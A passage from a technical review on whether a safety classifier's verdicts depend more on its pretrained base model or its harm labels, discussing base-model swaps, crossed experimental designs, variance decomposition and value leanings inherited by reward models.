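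| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | A limit on tokens cuts long inputs at different points, and disguised or foreign words may break into more pieces | Cut inputs by characters instead, and compare disagreement on plain and disguised versions of the same text |
| Chat template, the markers that show who is speaking | Each instruction-tuned model expects its own markers | Train extra copies with one plain format for every base model |
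| Size | Larger models usually understand difficult text better | Add a second size from one of the model families |
| Earlier safety training | The base model may already have learned another company's policy | Compare the pretrained, instruction-tuned and guard versions of one model |
| Best learning rate | A rate that suits one model may not suit another | Try the same list of rates on every base model, using validation data |

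The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, needs the most care. Using the same rate for every base model may leave one of them half-trained or make its training unstable. That judge would make more mistakes, and the auditor might wrongly blame its pretraining. It is fairer to try the same few rates on every base model and keep the best one for each. Running the swap with both the shared rate and the best rate for each model shows whether the result depends on this choice.

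### Similar accuracy, different strictness

When Rao and colleagues swapped WildGuard's base model, they found "minimal variation" in its scores. But F1 on replies to adversarial prompts, which use jailbreak tactics, ranged from 64.9% to 72.6%. Chance may explain part of that gap, because the whole test started from 1,725 pairs of prompts and replies, and only some of them are adversarial. An auditor worried about disguised requests would still want to know about the gap, and could miss it by reading only the overall description.

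Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled swap in *CompanionSafe*. They built CompanionGuard, a judge for AI companions (chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners) that looks for 13 kinds of harm, including manipulation, infidelity, hate speech and self-harm. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, labeled simulated conversations and identified the unsafe replies. Each conversation ending at the first unsafe reply became an unsafe training example, and the same conversation ending one reply earlier became a safe one.

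The team fine-tuned three base models on 16,846 of these examples, with identical settings and a single seed. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each base model kept its own chat template. The test had 528 unsafe and 329 safe items. The counts in the last two columns were calculated from those totals and the published accuracy and F1.

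| Base model | Accuracy | F1 | Unsafe items caught | Safe items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.5% | 0.775 | 390 (74%) | 89 (27%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 68.3% | 0.753 | 414 (78%) | 158 (48%) |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 67.0% | 0.699 | 328 (62%) | 83 (25%) |

The two Qwen versions differ by only 1.3 points in accuracy, or 11 items, because the Qwen3 version caught 86 more unsafe items but also wrongly flagged 75 more safe ones. The two must therefore have disagreed on at least 161 items, or 19% of the test.

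That minimum comes entirely from a difference in strictness. The Qwen3 version flagged 572 items and the Qwen3Guard version 411, and raising the Qwen3 version's threshold might remove much of the disagreement. The 5-point accuracy gap between the Llama Guard and Qwen3 versions may also come from strictness rather than different judgments about harm. The Qwen3 version caught slightly more unsafe items but also raised many more false alarms, and nobody knows how the two would compare at the same false alarm rate.

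The Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard versions happen to have nearly equal false alarm rates. The Llama Guard version wrongly flagged only six more safe items but caught 62 more unsafe ones. A small change of threshold is unlikely to close that gap. A different seed probably wouldn't either, since the two F1 scores are 7.6 points apart and ARBITER's F1 had a standard deviation of at most 1.1 points across seeds. The gap could still come from a learning rate that suited Llama Guard better than Qwen3Guard.

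The swap also gives some evidence about the effect of earlier safety training. Alibaba made Qwen3Guard 8B by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on its own safety labels, so the two have the same architecture and size. After CompanionGuard's training, the Qwen3Guard version flagged far fewer items, both safe and unsafe, than the Qwen3 version. This could be a lingering effect of Alibaba's policy, which was not written for companion chatbots. When Liao and colleagues gave the original Qwen3Guard their policy without fine-tuning it, it scored zero on disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity.

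The original guard models' verdicts did not predict how the fine-tuned judges would compare. Under their own policies, and before any training on companion conversations, Llama Guard caught 120 of the 528 unsafe items and Qwen3Guard caught 249. After both were trained on the same examples, Llama Guard caught more than Qwen3Guard. Testing base models before fine-tuning therefore can't replace fine-tuning each one on the same labels and comparing the results.

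All three versions of CompanionGuard learned to imitate Claude Sonnet 5's labels, and the test measured their agreement with its labels. Only the Llama Guard version was also tested on two sets of real conversations, so the base-model comparison doesn't show how the three perform relative to each other on unfamiliar data.

### Six base models on familiar and unfamiliar tools

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust No Tool*, did compare base models on both kinds of data. Their judge, VISTA-Guard, assesses actions by AI agents rather than harmful text. An agent tries an external tool three times and then proposes a final call to it. Some of the tools are malicious but behave normally until the final call meets a hidden condition. The judge's input is a structured summary of what happened, including the number of warnings and the settings in the final call, and its output is whether to allow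 the call.

The researchers fine-tuned six base models on the same data with the same settings. They split the 1,970 familiar episodes into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They also tested each base model on 9,216 episodes with unfamiliar tools. Their score penalizes both kinds of error:

score = 100 − 2 × (% of malicious calls allowed) − 1.5 × (% of safe calls blocked)

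Negative scores count as zero. Each pair of error rates in the table gives the share of malicious calls allowed, followed by the share of safe calls blocked. The familiar scores are averages over the five parts, so they don't exactly match the combined error rates.

| Base model | Errors, familiar tools | Score | Errors, unfamiliar tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.2%, 5.0% | 84.2 | 2.4%, 25.5% | 56.9 |
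| Qwen3 8B | 7.6%, 11.6% | 67.6 | 7.9%, 31.0% | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6%, 10.6% | 64.9 | 9.5%, 24.1% | 44.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 6.6%, 15.1% | 64.2 | 2.0%, 40.4% | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6%, 18.8% | 62.6 | 3.4%, 37.0% | 37.8 |
| Meta CWM 32B | 5.2%, 40.4% | 39.0 | 7.5%, 61.5% | 0.0 |

Yan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the structured input, not the base model, matters most. When they kept Llama 3.1 and replaced the structured summary with the raw record, the score fell by about 12 points, but scores for the five base models with seven or eight billion weights differ by almost 22 points. Most of that range comes from Mistral, whose score varied from 60.8 to 100 across the five parts. The other four models are within 5 points of one another, with standard deviations of about 10 to 12 points, so their order means little.

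The largest base model, CWM, did worst, perhaps because of how it was trained. The team updated all the weights of every model at a learning rate of 0.0002, far above the usual rate for full fine-tuning of models this large. CWM's score had a standard deviation of 37.8 points across the five parts, which suggests its training was unstable. A search over learning rates would show whether CWM is really a poor base for this judge.

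The results on unfamiliar tools show that classifiers with similar average scores can still disagree on individual calls. OLMo 2 and Qwen3 score similarly on both familiar and unfamiliar tools. Their error rates imply that they disagree on at least 1.0% of malicious calls and 3.5% of safe ones for familiar tools, and at least 5.9% and 9.4% for unfamiliar tools. OLMo 2 becomes much stricter than Qwen3 on unfamiliar tools, allowing fewer malicious calls and blocking more safe ones, but this barely changes the gap between their scores.

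Across all five smaller base models, the range in the share of safe calls blocked grew much less, from 13.8 points on familiar tools to 16.3 on unfamiliar ones. This is weak evidence that the base model matters more on unfamiliar inputs, especially since the team reports only one result per base model on unfamiliar tools.

A pretrained base model did not always help. Yan and colleagues trained a classifier that uses weighted word counts and no language model. It scored 55.2 on familiar tools and 50.3 on unfamiliar ones, where it beat every base model except Mistral. The judges in this experiment read counts and settings, so what the base models learned about harm in pretraining may have helped little. Changing the base model could have a different effect on judges that read ordinary conversations.

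### Moving the same training targets between model families

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, tested small base models from three families with three seeds each. While a chatbot is still writing a reply, their judge, StreamGuard, estimates how harmful the finished reply is likely to be, so it can intervene before the harmful part appears.

To produce the training targets, the team cut existing replies short and had four language models continue each one four times. Qwen3Guard then scored the 16 completed replies, and the average score became the target for the unfinished one. Different tokenizers split text at different points, so the team attached each target to the text rather than to a token number and could reuse the targets made for Llama to train Gemma and Qwen models.

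On a test of harmless replies that contain alarming words, judges built on Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B wrongly flagged 5.2%, 6.3% and 8.2% of the replies. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 0.8 points, so the gap between Gemma and Qwen is probably real. Qwen's larger size does not explain why it did worse. The Qwen and Gemma versions must have disagreed on at least about 3% of these replies on average, yet their average F1 scores on six standard tests of replies were close, at 80.1% for Qwen and 81.3% for Gemma.

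Size had a larger effect than family in one case. The judge built on the 0.3B-parameter Gemma model wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless replies, more than twice as many as the 1B version. In the Qwen family, moving from 0.6B to 1.7B parameters did not reduce false alarms. An auditor who compared the small Gemma model with the larger Qwen one would rank the two families in the wrong order.

Other models also influenced the targets. Two Llama models and two Qwen models continued the replies, and Qwen3Guard did the scoring. In a test that kept Llama 3 8B as the base and took all the continuations from one small model, the judge flagged 93.8% of unsafe replies by the end of the first unsafe sentence when the continuations came from Llama 3 8B, and 85.9% when they came from Qwen2.5 7B. Changing the base model made less difference on this measure, since the five small base models that shared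 the standard targets ranged only from 91.3% to 92.9%.

### Comparisons that also change the labels

Some papers compare judges with different base models but don't hold the labels fixed. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) asked whether small encoders could replace larger safety judges. An encoder reads a whole text in both directions and classifies it, while a decoder such as Llama reads from left to right and can also generate text. The team trained two Ettin encoders, with 150 and 400 million weights, on the majority verdicts of seven judges, including Llama Guard 3 and 4, and then compared the encoders with those judges.

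Ettin often did better than Llama Guard, but this doesn't show that encoders are better base models for a judge, because the two were trained on different labels. Ettin was trained on the pooled verdicts of seven judges, and Llama Guard was trained on Meta's labels instead. Comparing the base models alone would require fine-tuning a Llama model on the same pooled verdicts.

The two Ettin models are a small-scale test of changing the base model, because they were trained on the same labels but differ in size. On 42,899 new examples, the smaller model flagged 4.8% and the larger one 13.4%, so they disagreed on at least 8.6%. The team set both thresholds on validation data, but that did not keep the flag rates equal there. These rates are firmer evidence than the accuracy figures, because the test labels describe the prompts, while the judges had to assess the replies.

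Jeon and colleagues also measured how well the seven judges agreed with one another. Two judges that use the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different instructions had a kappa of 0.03, barely above chance. Two others that use models from different companies, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a kappa of 0.67. These judges are prompted rather than fine-tuned, but the result is a good reason to keep the policy text fixed when swapping base models.

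In *TRACE*, Wu and colleagues found that judges built on Qwen models generally did better than judges of similar size built on Llama, Mistral or Gemma. They suggest that the base model's abilities are a key factor, but the training data also differed. Every Qwen-based judge had at least 200,000 training examples, compared with 86,759 for the Mistral-based WildGuard and 10,500 for the Gemma-based ShieldGemma.

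Two judges in the comparison, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and NVIDIA's NemotronGuard, share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. NemotronGuard was trained on about 515,000 examples. On final responses, it had an F1 of 80.8%, almost 15 points above Llama Guard 3. This gap between judges with the same base model is as large as many of the gaps between model families. On reasoning traces, NemotronGuard also beat Qwen3Guard 8B, 77.7% to 75.7%.

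Wu and colleagues make a similar comparison between Qwen3Guard 8B and YuFeng-XGuard 8B, two judges that both use Qwen3 8B. YuFeng-XGuard was trained on more than twice as many examples and did better on traces and final responses. The researchers call this suggestive but not causal, because data quality and training settings also differ. The same caution applies to their claim about model families.

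### The missing verdict counts

None of these papers reports how often judges that differ only in their base model disagree. The kappa values from Jeon and colleagues compare individual verdicts, but those judges also differed in their instructions or training. For the base swaps, the published averages and error rates give only minimum rates of disagreement, which can be far below the true rates.

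The base-model swaps are better evidence about how strict a classifier is than about which inputs it treats as harmful. With the same labels, changing the base model shifted the false positive rate by up to 23 percentage points in CompanionGuard, and by 14 points among VISTA-Guard's smaller base models. The evidence that equally strict classifiers differ in which inputs they flag comes mainly from the Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard versions of CompanionGuard, which were each trained once and tested only on data similar to their training data.

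Training one version of CompanionGuard took about half an hour on eight graphics processors, so training each of the three base models with five seeds would provide better evidence in less than eight hours. Even sooner, Liao and colleagues could supplement the scores by publishing the three existing versions' verdicts on the 857 test items, which would show how many items received opposite verdicts from different versions.

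## Crossing several base models with several label sets

Swapping only the base model can't show whether it matters more than the labels, because the labels stay the same. Suppose switching from Llama to Qwen changes 5% of verdicts. That is more than the labels' effect if new labels would change 1% of verdicts, but less if they would change 30%.

In a crossed design, researchers train every base model on every label set and repeat each combination with several seeds. Three base models, three label sets and five seeds make 45 classifiers, which is enough to compare the effects of the base model and the labels on the same inputs.

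### Dividing the variance

For a single input, each judge's score can be written as

score = overall mean + base effect + label-set effect + interaction + seed noise

A base model's effect is the difference between the average score of all judges built on it and the overall mean. A label set's effect is the same difference for all judges trained on that label set. The interaction is the part of a combination's average score that these two effects don't explain. It appears when the same change of labels shifts scores differently on different base models. Seed noise is the difference between one judge's score and the average for its combination.

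In this invented example, two base models are each fine-tuned on two label sets, with two seeds per combination. The resulting eight judges score a familiar message from 0 (harmless) to 100 (harmful).

| Familiar message | Label set 1 | Label set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 82, 86 | 40, 44 |
| Qwen | 74, 78 | 36, 40 |

1. The overall mean is 60.
2. The Llama judges average 63 and the Qwen judges 57, so the base effect is +3 or −3.
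3. The judges trained on label set 1 average 80 and the others 40, so the label-set effect is +20 or −20.
4. From these effects, the Llama judges with label set 1 should average 60 + 3 + 20 = 83. They average 84, so the interaction is +1. In the other combinations it is also 1 point, up or down.
5. Each judge is 2 points from the average of its combination, which is the seed noise.

Squaring each effect and summing over the eight judges gives 8 × 3² = 72 for the base model, 8 × 20² = 3,200 for the labels, 8 × 1² = 8 for the interaction and 8 × 2² = 32 for the seed. Dividing each sum by the total, 3,312, gives its share of the variance.

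The same eight judges then score an unfamiliar message, also invented:

| Unfamiliar message | Label set 1 | Label set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 75, 85 | 45, 55 |
| Qwen | 25, 35 | 35, 45 |

The mean is now 50, and the effects are 15 points for the base model, 5 for the labels, 10 for the interaction and 5 for the seed.

| Source of variance | Familiar message | Unfamiliar message |
|---|---|---|
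| Base model | 2% | 60% |
| Label set | 97% | 7% |
| Interaction | 0.2% | 27% |
| Seed | 1% | 7% |

The labels almost entirely determine the familiar score, while the base model has the largest effect on the unfamiliar score. Because the base model and labels interact strongly, the unfamiliar score can't be divided into a fixed share for each. Switching from label set 2 to label set 1 raises the Llama judges' average by 30 points but lowers the Qwen judges' by 10, so the average label effect, a 10-point rise, doesn't describe either group.

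For a whole test set, researchers should calculate the sums of squares for each input and add them up before dividing. If they average the scores across inputs first, a base model that raises some scores and lowers others can seem to have no effect.

Seed noise also inflates the other shares. *SafetyRepro* (2026), a study of unstable rankings on safety benchmarks, reports both raw shares and a corrected measure called omega squared:

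corrected share = (sum of squares − d × noise) / (total + noise)

Here d is the number of base models minus one for the base model's share, and the number of label sets minus one for the labels' share. For the interaction, d is the product of those two values. The noise is the seed's sum of squares divided by the difference between the number of judges and the number of combinations. For the unfamiliar message, the noise is 200/(8 − 4) = 50, and the corrected shares are 57% for the base model, 5% for the labels and 25% for the interaction.

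Converting scores to yes-or-no verdicts can change how much of the variation is attributed to each factor. With a threshold of 50, both Llama judges with label set 1 flag the unfamiliar message, one of the two Llama judges with label set 2 flags it, and none of the Qwen judges do. If a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the base model's raw share is still 60%, but the interaction's share falls from 27% to 7% and the seed's share rises from 7% to 27%.

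A threshold can also create an interaction between base model and labels. Suppose a message scores 20, one change of base model adds 20 points and one change of labels adds another 20. The four combinations score 20, 40, 40 and 60, so there is no interaction in the scores. If the threshold is between 40 and 60, only the last combination flags the message, and the variance in verdicts divides equally among base model, labels and interaction. Researchers should report an analysis of the scores, to show each factor's effect, and one of the verdicts, which are what users would experience.

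### Swapping instruction data between OLMo and T5

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a crossed experiment on chat models to find out where language models get cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgment that psychologists have documented in people. For example, a model shows anchoring if it allocates a larger share of a budget when first asked whether the share should be more than 74% than it does without that question.

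The researchers used OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's T5-11B. After their developers instruction-tuned them, the two models leaned in opposite directions on some biases. For example, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50 on a test of belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Scores run from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. But the developers had used different instruction data, so either the data or the base model could have caused the difference.

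Itzhak and colleagues therefore trained both base models, OLMo and T5, on both datasets. Tulu-2, originally used for OLMo, consists of conversations, while Flan, originally used for T5, combines over 1,000 language tasks. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match Tulu-2 in size. Using three seeds per combination gave them 12 models, which they tested for 32 biases. Thirty of the biases had 1,000 test cases each, built from 200 workplace scenarios.

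On belief bias, the leanings followed the base model. OLMo trained on Flan averaged −0.23, and T5 trained on Tulu-2 averaged 0.08.

To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in 32-dimensional space. They grouped the points by base model, then by instruction data, and measured how well each grouping separated them. They repeated this with 6,000 scores per model, one for each scenario of the 30 biases.

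One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model, let a be its average distance from the other models in its group and b its average distance from the models in the other group. Its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. They also used the Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares the spread between groups with the spread within them and is higher when the groups are better separated, and the Davies–Bouldin index, which is lower when they are.

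| Models and scores | Grouping | Silhouette | Calinski–Harabasz | Davies–Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo and T5, 32 scores | Random | 0.014 | 1.07 | 3.29 |
| | Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.65 | 2.65 |
| | Base model | 0.104 | 2.75 | 2.04 |
| OLMo and T5, 6,000 scores | Random | 0.006 | 1.09 | 3.45 |
| | Instruction data | 0.034 | 1.44 | 2.87 |
| | Base model | 0.066 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| Llama 2 and Mistral, 6,000 scores | Random | −0.001 | 1.02 | 2.04 |
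| | Instruction data | 0.014 | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| | Base model | 0.096 | 1.66 | 1.55 |

Grouping by base model did better on every measure. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, also nearly reproduced the division by base model when it sorted the models into two groups using the 6,000 scores and no information about their training. But the groups overlap a great deal. On the 32 scores, two models with different base models were on average only 12% farther apart than two with the same one. Two models with different instruction data were 4% farther apart than two with the same data.

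The last three rows come from a check on six models that other groups had already fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using either Tulu-2 or a set of shared ChatGPT conversations. The main experiment used LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and so might have favored the base model. The six models were fully fine-tuned, so the check avoids this possible bias. However, six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best grouping would arise by chance one time in ten.

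Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that the seed adds little variation. The shares of variance across all 32 biases can be calculated from their published scores for each seed. The base model accounts for roughly 20%, the instruction data for 13%, the interaction between them for 11% and the seed for 56%. Correcting for noise lowers the first three to about 12%, 6% and 4%. By the corrected figures, the base model mattered about twice as much as the instruction data, but the seed mattered more than either for a single model's score on a single bias.

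The balance also varied from one bias to another, as these averages over three seeds show:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (wording changes the choice) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Mental accounting (treating equal sums of money differently) | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.02 |

Framing depended on the base model, and loss aversion depended on the data. Mental accounting seems to have depended on the combination of the two, but with only three seeds, and 32 biases to choose from, a pattern like that could be due to chance.

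These results don't carry over directly to safety judges. Tulu-2 and Flan train a model to follow instructions in general, and neither was designed to teach it how to respond to an anchor or a potential loss. A judge's labels train it on the same task it is tested on, so they should matter much more than the instruction data did here, at least on familiar inputs.

### How the choice of models changes the percentages

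Reward models are closer to safety judges because developers train them directly on verdicts about which answer is better. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from five base models, each with seven or eight billion weights, using two sets of preferences, the Tulu and Skywork mixes. Three of the base models were successive versions of Tulu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B. The others were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The shares below are calculated from the published scores on three parts of the RewardBench 2 test.

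| Part of the test | Base model | Preference data | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: preferring a refusal to three harmful answers | 37% | 60% | 3% |
| Focus: preferring the answer that is on topic | 5% | 86% | 9% |
| Math: preferring the correct solution | 65% | 0.1% | 35% |

The published scores are for the best run of each combination of base model and preference data, so the interaction between the two can't be separated from noise. Still, the ten reward models' math scores depended mostly on the base model, and their safety scores depended mostly on the preference data.

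The safety result also depends on which base models are included. Among the three versions of Tulu, the base model accounts for 2% of the variance and the data for 97%. Between Llama and Qwen, the base model accounts for 72% and the data for 28%. The data had a fairly similar effect in both cases, with Skywork raising the average score by 7.8 points for the Tulu versions and 5.3 points for Llama and Qwen. The data's share is smaller for Llama and Qwen because they differ much more from each other than the Tulu versions do. Choosing two very similar label sets would also shrink the data's share, so researchers should report the effects in points or changed verdicts alongside the percentages.

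The amount of training data also matters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on two sources of preferences and compared how the models ranked words related to values. Changing the source made little difference to the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions, but adding data narrowed it, and about 100,000 preferences removed most of the gap. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both when trained on that many preferences. A crossed experiment with 10,000 labels could therefore find a larger base effect than one with 100,000. The researchers used fixed seeds, so they could not measure how much the results vary from seed to seed.

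### Partial crossings of safety judges

Nobody appears to have published a fully crossed experiment on safety judges, with several pretrained base models, several sets of harm labels and repeated seeds. The closest evidence comes from combining results in the ARBITER paper. Islam and colleagues compared ARBITER, which has eight billion weights, with two LEG judges, which have 86 million and 304 million according to *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026). Each judge was trained once on Aegis 2.0 and once on WildGuardMix, then tested on both datasets and on ToxicChat. The table divides the variance in their F1 scores.

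| Test | Model | Label set | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.2% | 99% | 1% |
| WildGuardMix | 21% | 72% | 7% |
| ToxicChat | 38% | 53% | 9% |

The model's share was largest on ToxicChat, the only test unfamiliar to all the judges. After training on WildGuardMix, the judges had F1 scores of 55.3 to 68.0 on ToxicChat, compared with 86.9 to 89.1 on WildGuardMix. We would expect this pattern if the base model matters more on unfamiliar inputs. But ARBITER also differs from LEG in size and in writing out arguments before its verdict, so the model's share can't be attributed to the base model alone.

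Other experiments cross only some of the necessary factors. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes training Mistral 7B and a model with 300 million weights on both ToxicChat and WildGuard data. The larger model had no significant advantage on either dataset. However, each classifier was tested only on the dataset it was trained on, so the labels and the test changed together and their effects can't be separated.

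In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained judges from three base models with three seeds each, and the judges' average F1 ranged from 80.0 to 82.9. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) crossed two model architectures with two training methods and several output formats, using up to 15 seeds per combination. Each study used only one set of labels, so neither shows how the effect of the labels compares with that of the base model.

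*All You Need is "Love"* (2018) trained several kinds of hate speech classifier on each of four datasets. The models performed similarly within each dataset, and classifiers trained on one dataset did poorly on the others. That suggests the data mattered more than the type of model, but the study predates BERT, so it can't show the effect of a modern base model.

### A crossed experiment for harm labels

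A practical version would train judges of chatbot replies from four base models of similar size, such as Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Versions without instruction tuning are preferable because they have had less exposure to their developers' safety policies. The labels could come from Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, which all have public harm labels for replies. With five seeds per combination, the experiment needs 60 judges. At CompanionGuard's training speed, training them on 10,000 examples each should take less than 30 hours on similar equipment, not counting the search for learning rates.

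That search should cover every combination. Alderete and colleagues found that full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points at conventional learning rates, but on one of their two architectures the gap closed once they tuned both rates the same way.

The three datasets need cleaning and matching before training:

- **Remove duplicates and test items.** Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test rows in Aegis 2.0 shared a prompt with the training data, and that 34 of these had conflicting labels. One training file also repeated 3,363 unsafe prompts.
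- **Match the size and the share of harmful examples.** *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) did this for hate speech by reducing every dataset to two labels and resampling each to 30% hateful. Each seed should draw its own 10,000 examples, so that the luck of the draw counts as noise and not as a label effect.
- **Put the harm categories on one list.** Matching them by name is not enough. According to a review, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), "hate speech" in one dataset was very different from "hate speech" in another. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a more consistent method, in which GPT-4.1 sorted WildGuard's unsafe examples into 14 categories. Here, one model could sort all three datasets, with people checking a sample. Categories that only one dataset covers should be analyzed separately.

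Swapping whole datasets changes the texts as well as their labels. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers could pool the replies from all three datasets, label every reply under each dataset's written policy, and train on the same texts with each set of labels. The share of replies whose label changes between policies would also measure how much the label sets differ. People, or a model unrelated to the four base models, should do the labeling.

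The test should include held-out replies from each dataset and several unfamiliar kinds of text. Na lists public tests of replies, such as HarmBench and XSTest, and the reasoning traces collected by Wu and colleagues would be further from the training data. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that classifiers trained on WildGuardMix caught most harmful items in other datasets but raised many false alarms at the usual threshold of 0.5. Researchers should therefore also compare verdicts at equal flag rates, as in a base swap.

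Researchers should decide before training what would count as a base-dominated result. A reasonable standard for unfamiliar replies would require all of the following:

- The base model's corrected share of the variance is at least twice the labels' share, and a 95% interval for the ratio, found by resampling the test replies, stays above 1.
- The interaction's share is smaller than the base model's.
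- The base model still has the larger share after leaving out any one base model or label set.
- Changing the base model changes at least 5 percentage points more verdicts than changing the seed.

The third requirement matters because four base models are a small sample, and one unusual model could produce most of the effect. If the interaction is the largest share, the researchers should instead report the effect of each label change separately for each base model.

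## Tracing a particular leaning from the base model into the judge

A crossed experiment can show that the base model causes much of the variation in verdicts, but not which of its associations are responsible. An auditor may want to know, for example, whether a judge wrongly flags harmless messages about gay people because its base model had already linked the word "gay" with insults. To investigate, researchers measure a leaning (a consistent tendency to score one kind of content higher than another) in the base model and again after fine-tuning.

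### Measuring before and after fine-tuning

1. Measure the leaning in several untuned base models. An untuned model can't give usable verdicts, but it does assign probabilities to words. Researchers can check, for example, how often it completes "A gay person is" with a negative word, and compare that with other groups.
2. Fine-tune them all on the same labels, as in a base swap.
3. Measure the leaning in the judges, for example by comparing how often they wrongly flag harmless messages about each group.
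4. Check whether the base models with the strongest leanings produced the judges with the strongest leanings.

If both measurements use the same scale, they also show how much of the leaning survived fine-tuning. For example, if two base models rank a set of words 40 places apart and the judges built on them rank the same words 10 places apart, a quarter of the gap remains.

Two base models are too few for step 4, because the judges would rank in the same order as their base models half the time by chance. Even a strong correlation across many base models would not prove that the judges got their leanings from the base models. The pretraining text and the labelled examples often contain the same prejudices, so a judge could have learned a prejudice from either. To find out which source is responsible, researchers have to change the base model's leaning and keep the labels, or remove the relevant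 labelled examples and keep the base model.

### Agency and communion in ten reward models

Christian and colleagues did the most detailed study of this kind, on ten leading reward models from a public leaderboard. Six were built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2. The researchers had each reward model score every word on a list as a possible answer to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the versions asked about the best thing and half about the worst. They then ranked the words by score.

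The words came from a list that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", are about achieving one's own goals. Communion words, such as "love" and "friends", are about relationships with other people.

When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that gave agency words high scores whatever the question would not show this reversal. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

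The Llama-based models favoured agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring answers included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while those of the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words.

Christian and colleagues also tested words for five moral values, with less consistent results. The Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as the best thing and lower as the worst thing, as we would expect if the models' values really differed. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction on both questions. Those models may just have scored certain words higher regardless of the question.

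The ten models differ in more than their base. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion weights, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than eight billion. Several share a developer, so the ten are not independent cases. The researchers therefore looked for the same split in the base models.

The researchers measured the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers. For the best thing, Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher. The pattern again reversed for the worst thing. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions showed this pattern, so Meta's and Google's instruction tuning can't be its only source.

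### A score for the difference between two base models

A list chosen in advance could miss larger differences between two base models, so Christian and colleagues also compared the models' probabilities for every token that appears in both vocabularies.

The method comes from the mathematics of training a chatbot with a reward model. In theory, this training multiplies the probability of each answer by an amount that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The calculation also works in reverse. If one model gives an answer with probability p and another gives it with probability q, log(q/p) is proportional to the reward that would have turned the first model into the second, apart from an added constant. The formula applies even if nobody trained one model from the other.

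In practice, the plain log ratio can be very large for tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying it by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The table applies the formula to invented probabilities, with natural logarithms.

| Answer | Gemma (p) | Llama (q) | Log ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.40 | 2.08 | 0.47 |
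| Love | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 | −0.48 |
| Life | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| A stray symbol | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The stray symbol is the biggest difference between the models by the plain log ratio, although Llama would write it only once in 100 million answers. The weighted score for the symbol is close to zero, which leaves "Freedom" and "Love" at opposite ends of the scale.

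The real results were similar. Of the roughly 85,500 tokens the researchers scored for the "greatest thing ever" question, "Freedom" leaned furthest towards Llama, at 0.50. "Love" leaned further towards Gemma than any other word, at −0.39, and only a formatting symbol scored lower. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

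The team tested the score by giving Gemma a known leaning. They trained it to answer with ten words about authority, such as "tradition" and "obedience", and compared the trained model with the original. When prompts used the training format, those ten words received the ten highest scores.

An auditor could use this score to choose what to test in a judge. It compares only the base models, so it can't show whether a difference survives fine-tuning.

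### How much preference data the leaning survives

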